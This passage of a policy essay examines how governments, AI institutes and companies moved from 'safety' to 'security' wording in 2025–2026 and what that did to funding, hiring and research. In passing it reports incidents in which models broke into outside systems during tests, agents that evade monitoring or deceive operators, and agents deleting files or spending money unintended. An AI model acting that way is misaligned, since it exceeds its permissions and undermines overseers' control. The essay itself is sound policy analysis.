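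Researchers who study bias in AI are much more exposed. The list that Rohner and colleagues used includes "bias", "biased", "women" and "equity". Relabelling a fairness audit as a reliability test would not hide it from a reviewer who read past the title, because it would still compare outcomes by race or sex. What happened to the NIH projects suggests that some of these researchers would recast their aims and others would lose their grants or look for different funders.

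Switching costs are probably lower in AI than in virology. Many safety projects use the same models, code and computing equipment, so a team can often change its question without building a new laboratory. Many of the field's researchers are also early in their careers and have had less time to specialise. Myers's fourfold figure is therefore probably too high for them, which makes real changes of topic more likely than in biomedicine and cheaper for a funder to bring about. But Myers counts scientists' preferences as part of the switching cost, and people who took up alignment because they fear losing control of AI may be unusually reluctant to leave it.

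AI safety researchers also have more alternatives to government funding. A quarter of Kempner's respondents became more likely to seek money outside NIH, but all but eight of the 82 had already applied to NIH again, because they believed that only federal grants could pay for large projects. Climate researchers have looked abroad. Dana Fisher, a professor at American University, once studied American climate policy with a grant from Norway. An AI safety researcher can apply to Schmidt Sciences or to an international fund such as the Alignment Project, or take a job at a company, and so has less need to reword anything for a government.

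But other funders have preferences too. The Danish researchers felt pressed to adapt partly because private sponsors had concentrated money on particular specialties, and AI companies could do the same through grants and hiring. Private money may not fully protect university researchers from politics either, if economists at federally dependent universities changed even the papers that acknowledged no federal support. An independent laboratory that receives no government money is probably better protected.

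The new programmes are short, which for now gives researchers a reason to reword their proposals rather than change their research. DARPA pays for only a year's work at a time, and the Alignment Project has had a single round, so a professor would be unwise to train a doctoral student for either label alone. NSF's older four-year safety grants could have supported a student through most of a thesis, so the loss of such long grants might matter more to the field than the change of words.

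Following individual projects across a change of wording would show what happened to the research better than counting how often researchers write "AI safety". Each project's code, test data and published experiments could be compared before and after the change, and a funder has less reason to edit these than the text of a grant. NIH's total for minority health research is mined from the text of grants, and it fell when people edited that text. In the awards that Xie and colleagues analysed, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects that had lost the label after dropping a population's name. A similar count of AI grants could show a steep fall in "safety" research even if the same teams were running the same experiments under "security".

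## Company wording and hiring

Companies depend less than universities on government grants, and the leading AI developers never dropped the word "safety" as much as governments did. OpenAI removed it from one formal mission statement, but in 2026 the company and its competitors still used it in reports, interviews and policy papers. When companies signed joint texts, they mostly accepted the host's wording. It is less clear whether the official change of wording has affected whom employers hire, because headcounts and senior appointments don't show what skills the jobs required.

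### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American non-profits must describe their mission on their annual tax return, Form 990. The wording has some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which became public in November 2025, gave the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" had gone, and in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* he connected the change with OpenAI's conversion into a business more focused on profit.

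OpenAI did drop the word "safely", as reported. But Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, was wrong to write that every earlier filing included it. Willison extracted the text for each year and found that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, although it had mentioned "safe" AI from the start.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | It wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
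| 2021 | Its own goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | It kept that goal and added that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing |

OpenAI deleted almost the whole statement in 2024, including a promise to spread the benefits of AI widely and a description of itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to Gioino, investors had put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless the company restructured. The restructuring left the non-profit foundation with a 26 percent stake. The company therefore had a strong commercial reason to remove the phrase about financial return. A wish to please the Trump administration would not explain that deletion, so the restructuring is the better explanation for the edit as a whole.

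In OpenAI's own account, which Gioino quotes, the company rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", the company wrote. Earlier wording gives this account some support. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had already stated the mission in nearly the same words as in the 2024 return, and promised to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The company had used the short version in public for years while giving the tax authority a longer one.

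However, the explanation makes safety part of the plan rather than the goal, and a company can change a plan more easily. Ebrahim objected that neither the foundation nor the business now has a mission that explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards to account. That loss matters even if nobody at OpenAI stopped an experiment because of the change in wording.

### Frameworks, teams and reports

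The titles of companies' risk frameworks are a poor guide to any retreat from the word "safety". These frameworks are published rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies left "safety" out of the title while governments were founding institutes with the word in their names. Google DeepMind included it in the title of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta left it out of the title of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, but this is weak evidence of a response to Washington because Anthropic and OpenAI had made the same choice more than a year earlier.

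Team names can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team worked on controlling systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October. Both teams worked on subjects that many researchers would call AI safety, but a search for "safety" in team names would have missed both closures. They also happened before Trump won the election, while the US government still favoured the word.

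By 2026 the companies were using "safety" freely. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, an OpenAI policy paper from June, argued that the United States already had many of the building blocks of a "frontier safety framework". Its next sentence mentioned developers' partnerships with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an institute whose name no longer included "safety". Google titled its October report on a new model *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

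*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC in September that the company had to be able to make "very confident safety cases". "Safety case" is a technical term in the field. The day before he spoke, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The halt is better evidence than a report title, because a company loses something when it stops a product.

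According to the blogger Goryachev, Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed an Open Secure AI Alliance in late July 2026, with voluntary security standards that the members define themselves. Judging whether "secure" replaces "safety" here would require knowing more about the alliance's work, since "secure" is the accurate word if the standards mainly protect AI systems from attackers. Two months later, Nvidia signed a text about developing AI "safely".

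### The White House accord

President Trump hosted that signing on 29 September 2026, the same day he ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Neither name includes "safety", although some of the headlines do.

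The word is in the agreement itself. Tom's Hardware quotes a sentence making every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The rest of the text, which runs to only 308 words, sets out four layers of checking:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
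2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump's signature is a partial exception to the White House's rejection of the word "safety". His officials had spent two years attacking the word as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he signed a text that includes it, along with a request that companies monitor the alignment of their models. He did not change his policy on regulation. Earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support "guardrails". Apparently he could accept the word once it described something companies would do themselves.

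The accord uses "safety" for roughly the same hazards that the British institute calls "security". It lists cyber-attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that act outside their instructions, but not bias or misinformation. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord while cutting all its research on discrimination.

The accord is also weak as a commitment. TechSpot found no penalties in it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Wheeler (2026) objected in a Brookings commentary, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that the developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories did leave room for firmer rules. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line saying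 that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

In July 2023, President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the companies promised to make sure products were safe before releasing them, but that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold anyone accountable. The 2026 text still doesn't name an auditor, but it adds the board committee and, after a summer of incidents in which models got into outside systems during tests, controls that apply during training as well as before release. On paper, the companies promised at least as much to a president who disliked the word "safety" as they had to Biden.

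### A mixed pattern

Within ten weeks of that signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to two more texts with different vocabularies. One was President Macron's Paris Call in November, which the French developer Mistral also signed, as Stanciuc reports. Government.nl published it as a declaration on "AI safety and security" that opens by committing to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The other was the Dumfries House Principles, drafted by a British-American foundation and negotiated over two months after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that the ten principles concern "responsible development" and a "human-centred approach". The word "safety" in that headline was the journalist's.

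| Date | Text or body | Main terms | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI's tax return for 2024 | "Safely" removed | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's policy paper | "Frontier safety framework" | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | Security | Member companies |
| September 2026 | White House accord | "Super intelligence", "safely", "alignment" | White House and companies |
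| October 2026 | Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon | "Responsibly and safely" | Google |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | "Safety and security" | French government |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | "Responsible", "human-centred" | Ditchley Foundation |

The pattern is mixed, but closer to no retreat than to a general one. The only clear deletion in the table is from OpenAI's mission statement, and it has a good commercial explanation. The joint texts are weak evidence of any one company's preferences, because the same firms signed all three in quick succession. The documents that companies wrote on their own in 2026 are more informative, and both examples here use a form of "safe". This selection is small, limited to prominent documents and weighted towards OpenAI, so it could miss a company that stopped using the word in less visible places, such as internal budgets or job titles.

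### How a label can change who is hired

The label used in a job title can affect a field long after people have stopped arguing about it. Suppose an institute wants someone to test whether AI agents try to evade monitoring. If it advertises for an alignment researcher, it will probably ask for experience training models and published work on their behaviour. If it advertises for a security researcher, it may ask for experience in penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with the owner's permission to find its flaws. People use the listed skills to decide whether to apply, so the two advertisements would attract different candidates for what is at first the same job.

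Either recruit could run the first set of tests, but they would propose different work next. The alignment researcher might want to study which kinds of training make a model evasive, while the penetration tester might want to build a container that an evasive model can't escape. Both projects are worth doing. But an institute that hired only penetration testers would gradually stop asking why models become evasive, without anyone deciding to. Those same people would later sit on hiring panels and write the next job advertisements.

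This takes years. Imagine a team in which 20 percent of staff are security specialists. Each year a fifth of the staff leave, and half of their replacements are security specialists. If people leave at the same rate whatever their speciality, the share rises as follows:

- after one year: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%
- after three years: about 35%
- after five years: about 40%

Even if recruitment changed sharply, most of the team would still have other backgrounds after five years. The team's makeup changes faster when it grows quickly, because new hires soon outnumber existing staff.

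The "security" label can also make some jobs harder to fill. Security specialists can work for many other employers, and the defence industry is growing. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, an analyst at an investors' event in October said that $13.5 billion of American defence spending would go to autonomous systems and AI. A public institute that rewrites its job advertisements around "security" has to compete with defence companies for staff. If it can't match their pay, it may hire machine-learning researchers anyway and train them in security.

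### What staffing shows so far

Britain's institute is the best place to look for such an effect, because it renamed itself and grew quickly. It aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. If it met that target and the two counts are comparable, at least two-fifths of its technical staff joined after the start of 2025, which is enough new people to change what an institute studies. Nearly all of them joined after the renaming that February.

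The organization's growing work on loss of control and its new team on social effects suggest that it did not recruit mostly for work on cyber-attacks. However, this evidence is indirect, because cyber specialists may have done some of the work on loss of control.

The American evidence is harder to use. The departures from the US institute had political causes that would have applied whatever the institute was called. NIST did delete "AI safety" from the skills it expected of its consortium's members, which is the first step in the chain, but these were skills for partner organisations to contribute, not requirements for job applicants.

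AI companies still use the word "safety", but some of the people working on it have left. ABC News reports that three OpenAI researchers said in October 2026 that the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team, had recently resigned. He called the White House accord "no substitute for hard law" and pointed out that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. The post gives only the researchers' side, so it can't establish why they lost their jobs. But if they are right, a company can discourage safety research without changing its wording, and checking its team names would not reveal the problem.

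Job advertisements would be more direct evidence than any of this. A researcher could compare archived advertisements from the two institutes and a few companies in 2024 and 2026, recording each job title and whether the employer required cybersecurity, biology, machine learning or social science. The researcher would have to separate required skills from desirable ones and count repeated advertisements only once. Without such a count, there is no good basis for saying whether the mix of skills has changed.

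Sample size would matter. If four of ten advertisements listed cybersecurity as a desired skill in 2024 and six of ten did in 2026, the rise of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 22 points and could easily be chance. With 100 advertisements in each year, the standard error would fall to about 7 points and the same rise would be convincing. A small institute may not publish 100 different advertisements in a year, so researchers would probably have to combine its results over several years.

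Shares can also mislead when an employer is growing. If an institute advertised 8 alignment posts out of 20 in one year and 12 out of 40 two years later, alignment's share of its advertisements would fall from 40 to 30 percent, even though the number of alignment posts rose by half.

Companies that kept the word "safety" would be a useful comparison for a renamed institute. Models became much better at cyber-attacks between 2024 and 2026, so every employer had reason to want more cybersecurity skills. If, for example, the share of job advertisements requiring those skills rose from 20 to 50 percent at the institute and from 20 to 45 percent at the companies, the new name could account for perhaps five points of the institute's rise. The comparison would be imperfect because an institute that serves police and intelligence agencies would want different people than a company would, whatever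 the institute was called.

### Where trainees go

Training programmes affect the field before anyone applies for a job, and some still use the word "safety". In the same newsletter that covered the accord, Hiscott and Hendrycks announced the Center for AI Safety's free online introduction to AI safety. A student who takes it will learn to think of the subject as safety, whatever a future employer calls it. But the course doesn't need any employer's approval and may not lead to a job, so its title is weak evidence that employers want people trained under that name.

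Placement figures, which show where a programme's graduates find work, would be stronger evidence if programmes classified jobs consistently. A graduate who joins the UK institute to test whether AI agents deceive their operators could be recorded under "AI safety", "security" or "government". If the programme changed its categories when the institute changed its name, its figures would show graduates leaving safety for security even though they were doing the same work. Figures could also overstate the number of graduates in safety, because a programme whose donors care about safety has a reason to count any job at a frontier AI company as safety work, even one that mainly involves making models more capable.

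Asking graduates what they worked on last month would avoid most of this trouble. The question would need repeating for several years, because a first job often reflects which employer happened to be recruiting, and a second job is a better sign of the subject the person has decided to stay in.

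## Estimating what a renaming costs

A renaming that ends a quarter of an institute's useful work can still be worthwhile, but only if the institute had a fair chance of closing under its old name. The hard parts of the estimate are deciding how much each kind of work is worth and working out what would have happened without the renaming. Institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore kept "safety" in their names, so they are a rough guide to the second.

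### The value that survives

An analyst can divide the institute's programme into strands, such as misuse testing or research on loss of control, and give each strand a share *s* of the programme's total value, so that the shares add up to 1. The analyst then estimates *r* for each strand, the fraction of it that continues after the renaming. The value kept, *V*, is the sum of *s* × *r* over all the strands.

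The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real institute.

| Strand | Share of value (*s*) | Fraction kept (*r*) | Value kept (*s* × *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse testing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Loss of control | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Social harms | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.74 |

This institute keeps 74 percent of its value. Of the 26 points it loses, 20 come from ending the work on social harms and 6 from cutting the work on loss of control.

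The shares are judgements about value, which budgets measure poorly. An audit of a benefits system for racial bias might cost little and spare thousands of people a wrongful investigation, while a large cyber test might only confirm what everyone already knew. The fraction *r* can be more than 1 if the new name brings a strand more money or staff than the old one would have.

### The comparison with closure

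A fair comparison includes the probability *p* that the government would have closed the institute if it had kept its name. Assuming that *p* is zero makes every renaming that loses work look like a mistake. If closure would leave nothing of value, keeping the old name has an expected value of 1 − *p*. Renaming is the better choice when *V* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *V*. In the example, the chance of closure has to exceed 26 percent.

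Some of an institute's value usually survives closure, since staff take their skills elsewhere and other people can keep using published tools. If a fifth of the value survives, the threshold rises to 0.26 ÷ 0.8, or about 33 percent. A new name may also fail to save the institute. If a renamed institute still had a 10 percent chance of closing, and closure left no value, its expected value would be 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67, and the threshold would again be about 33 percent.

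Agenda drift has a similar effect. Suppose the retained value falls by 10 percent a year, from 0.74 in the first year to 0.67 in the second and 0.60 in the third, as new grant calls and staff follow the new mandate. The average would be about 0.67, which would raise the threshold from 26 to about 33 percent.

That last figure assumes that the government would have closed the institute at the start. If the risk of closure were spread evenly over the three years, the institute would probably have done some work under its old name before closing, so it would take a higher risk to justify renaming, about 19 percent a year or about 47 percent over the whole period. The risk needed to justify a renaming therefore depends on whether an official expects one bad budget or years of hostility.

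Nobody can observe *p* after a renaming, because the institute no longer has its old name. In the American case, the threatened firings of February 2025 made a high estimate reasonable. But the relevant risk is only the part that a new name would remove, and the administration's draft title that May still included "safety", so the institute might have survived with the word in its name. A supporter who put the total risk of closure at 50 percent could still have thought that dropping the word lowered it by only 10 points.

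In Britain the government that renamed the institute was also its main supporter, so *p* was probably close to zero. On the example's figures, renaming would then be worthwhile only if the new name made the work on loss of control grow by two-thirds, to make up for the end of the work on social harms. British research on loss of control did grow, but it might well have grown as much under the old name. A defender of the renaming would do better to argue that the research on bias had little value, or that "security" gave the institute more influence over ministers, which this calculation leaves out.

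### When readers value the work differently

Halving the weight on social harms lowers their share from 0.2 to 0.1, so the shares add up to 0.9. Dividing each share by 0.9 restores the total to 1 and gives a value kept of 0.74 ÷ 0.9, or 0.82. The table also shows the result of doubling the weight. The three-year columns include the 10 percent annual fall and assume that any closure comes at the start.

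| Weight given to social harms | Value kept at first | Chance of closure needed | Three-year average kept | Chance of closure needed over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.82 | 18% | 0.74 | 26% |
| As in the example | 0.74 | 26% | 0.67 | 33% |
| Double | 0.62 | 38% | 0.56 | 44% |

Two people could agree on a 30 percent chance of closure and on what happened to every project, yet still disagree about whether to rename the institute. Better data on its output would not settle their disagreement, because at the outset a reader who halves the weight would accept the new name and one who doubles it would refuse.

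### How estimates go wrong

A funding shortage that began before a renaming can be wrongly blamed on the new name. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) found that the US institute had less announced funding than its counterparts in Britain, the European Union, Canada and Singapore, with at most $10 million authorised. That was nine months before the first renaming, so the loss of "safety" doesn't explain the institute's small budget.

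A budget cut that would have come anyway should be counted on both sides of the comparison. If such a cut reduced the example institute's output by a fifth, a year's work would be worth 0.59 under the new name and 0.8 under the old one. The ratio is still 0.74, so the chance of closure needed to justify renaming is still 26 percent. Applying the cut only to the new name would wrongly raise that threshold to 41 percent.

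Counting one loss twice is harder to avoid, because a lost strand shows up in several places. When a funder drops social harms from a grant call, researchers don't get the grants, the institute doesn't hire people to manage them, and nobody writes the papers. These are stages of a single loss, so an analyst who subtracted 0.2 for the grants and another 0.2 for the papers would put the value kept at 0.54 instead of 0.74. It is safer to measure the loss at one stage, preferably finished work, and use grants and staff only to predict work that is not yet finished. An analyst can also count the annual fall twice, because an *r* measured three years after the renaming already includes three years of drift.

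Work can also move to another funder. Suppose half of the research on social harms continued at universities with a charity's money. The institute would have lost all of that research but the country only half, and the value kept would be 0.84. The charity might also have funded the same research if the institute had closed, so the analyst has to count that 0.1 as value kept under closure too. The threshold is then 0.16 ÷ 0.9, about 18 percent.

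Some of that saving would be offset by other losses. A charity with a fixed budget must turn down other work to pay for the rescued research, and a university team, unlike a government institute, usually can't test models before release. Anyone counting work that has moved should therefore check what it displaced and whether it is as good as before.

### The institutes that kept the word

Institutes that never dropped "safety" can serve as a comparison for research output, as companies can for job advertisements. If output in a strand of research fell to 40 percent of its earlier level at the renamed institute, and to 80 percent over the same years at institutes that kept the word, the best estimate of *r* would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

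Canada, Japan and South Korea still had AI Safety Institutes in late 2026. Canada's industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, used the Canadian institute's name in a statement of 13 October, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop that month. The Korean name is unambiguous because Korean has separate words for safety (*anjeon*) and security (*anbo*), and Korean journalists use *anbo* for the renamed British institute.

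Singapore's institute still had "safety" in its name in August. Singapore AISI's *About us* places it among the country's digital agencies and research centres. India is a poor comparison. Its government announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, but the UK AI Security Institute does not list India among the international network's ten members, and it is unclear what name and programme the Indian institute had by late 2026.

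| Institute | What it is meant to work on | Recent work |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, kept "safety" | Risks of the most advanced AI systems, and tools to deal with them | Grants on misinformation, dialect bias and synthetic content in the courts; projects on deepfakes and AI agents |
| Japan, kept "safety" | Safe and secure use of AI, including its social impact | Guides to evaluation, data quality, incident response and finding faults by attacking a system |
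| South Korea, kept "safety" | Risks including misuse and loss of control | Tests of Korean models; checks before Kakao and the National Assembly used AI |
| Singapore, kept "safety" | Testing, safe design, content assurance and governance | Tests of models in several languages; guidance on testing whole systems |
| United Kingdom, renamed | Serious risks from advanced AI, with no focus on bias | Tests of cyber-attack ability, safeguards, loss of control and persuasion |
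| United States, renamed twice | National security risks, standards and foreign competition | Reviews of Chinese models; guides to measurement and incidents |

The Canadian institute differs most clearly from the British one in its work on social harms. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes ten grants announced in June 2025, some of them for work on misinformation. It also describes a research network started that November to make AI fairer to linguistic minorities by reducing dialect bias. British ministers had ruled out a focus on bias nine months earlier. Canada's example suggests that a national institute could have done such research in 2025, and that the lack of this research in Britain is a real loss.

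The Japanese and Korean mandates also allow for work on social harms. J-AISI (2026), the Japanese institute's own presentation, lists social impact first among the five areas in its scope. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the South Korean institute's founding mandate included abuse and loss of control, and the institute has since paid more attention to ordinary users. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said its plans include a website where the public can report harm from AI, perhaps as early as the start of 2027. He also said that AI that causes addiction in teenagers needs its own expert evaluators.

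The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists Singapore's four research areas. None mentions bias, although "content assurance" could include work on deepfakes. Keeping the word "safety" therefore allows research on social harms but doesn't guarantee it.

The renamed institutes have a stronger record of publishing tests of dangerous abilities. In October 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute's blog described tests of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper. Japan's institute has mostly published guides for others to use. Kim considers Britain the furthest ahead in evaluation methods, and he complained that companies don't invite his institute to test their models.

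Money and staff explain this better than names do. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports figures from a Korean lawmaker's office, converted into won. The Korean institute had six people to test models, five servers (two of them rented) and a budget of 8.9 billion won. Japan had raised its related budget to more than 80 billion won, about nine times Korea's, though that figure may cover more than the institute. Among the renamed institutes, Britain's had 121.6 billion won and America's 23.2 billion. Budgets vary so much within each group, renamed or not, that group averages would mean very little.

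Several of these governments were also expanding their institutes, whether or not they had renamed them. Japan planned to expand its institute from 31 staff to 60 in 2026 and eventually to 200, and the United States planned to go from 34 to 80. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports another C$50 million for the Canadian institute, on top of its initial C$50 million over five years. Growth at a renamed institute is therefore weak evidence that the new name attracted money. The word "safety" does not secure much money either. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) found that South Korea's plans for 2027 included less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust, against more than 6 trillion for performance and infrastructure.

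Priorities also changed at the institutes that kept their names. In October 2025 Kim told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that the leading institutes were shifting from hypothetical threats to malicious uses of AI. If he was right, some of the growth in British work on cyber-attacks would have happened without the change of name to "security". Thirteen months later he was putting more emphasis on AI agents that delete files or spend money when nobody intends any harm. His institute kept the same name throughout, so new products and incidents are a more likely cause of that change than a renaming.

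Another weakness of the comparison is that the institutes that kept "safety" were also exposed to the change of wording. Kim said that Britain had led the calls to take the word out of the international network's name, according to Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*. In June 2026 his institute signed an agreement with OpenAI. The news agency IANS (2026), in *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI*, described it as a partnership on "AI security", though the choice of word may be the translator's.

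Canada's partnership with Britain began in 2024 as the Science of AI Safety Partnership. In October 2026 the two governments renewed it as a partnership on AI security, adding common security standards and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. If Canadian research now shifts toward security too, comparing it with British research will understate the effect of renaming.

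Governments did not choose names at random. Those that kept "safety" may have faced less pressure from Washington or cared more about social harms to begin with. Either difference would make renaming appear to have caused more of the British and American losses than it did. No statistical method can remove this problem with only two renamed institutes and four others to compare. An analyst could reduce it by comparing one research area at a time, such as British and Canadian research on misinformation, and by checking what each government had planned before February 2025.

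Germany will eventually provide another case. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country formally decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute with both "safety" and "security" in its name. The paper describes the institute's scope as unsettled, so its first list of tasks will show whether officials include work on bias when the name contains both words.
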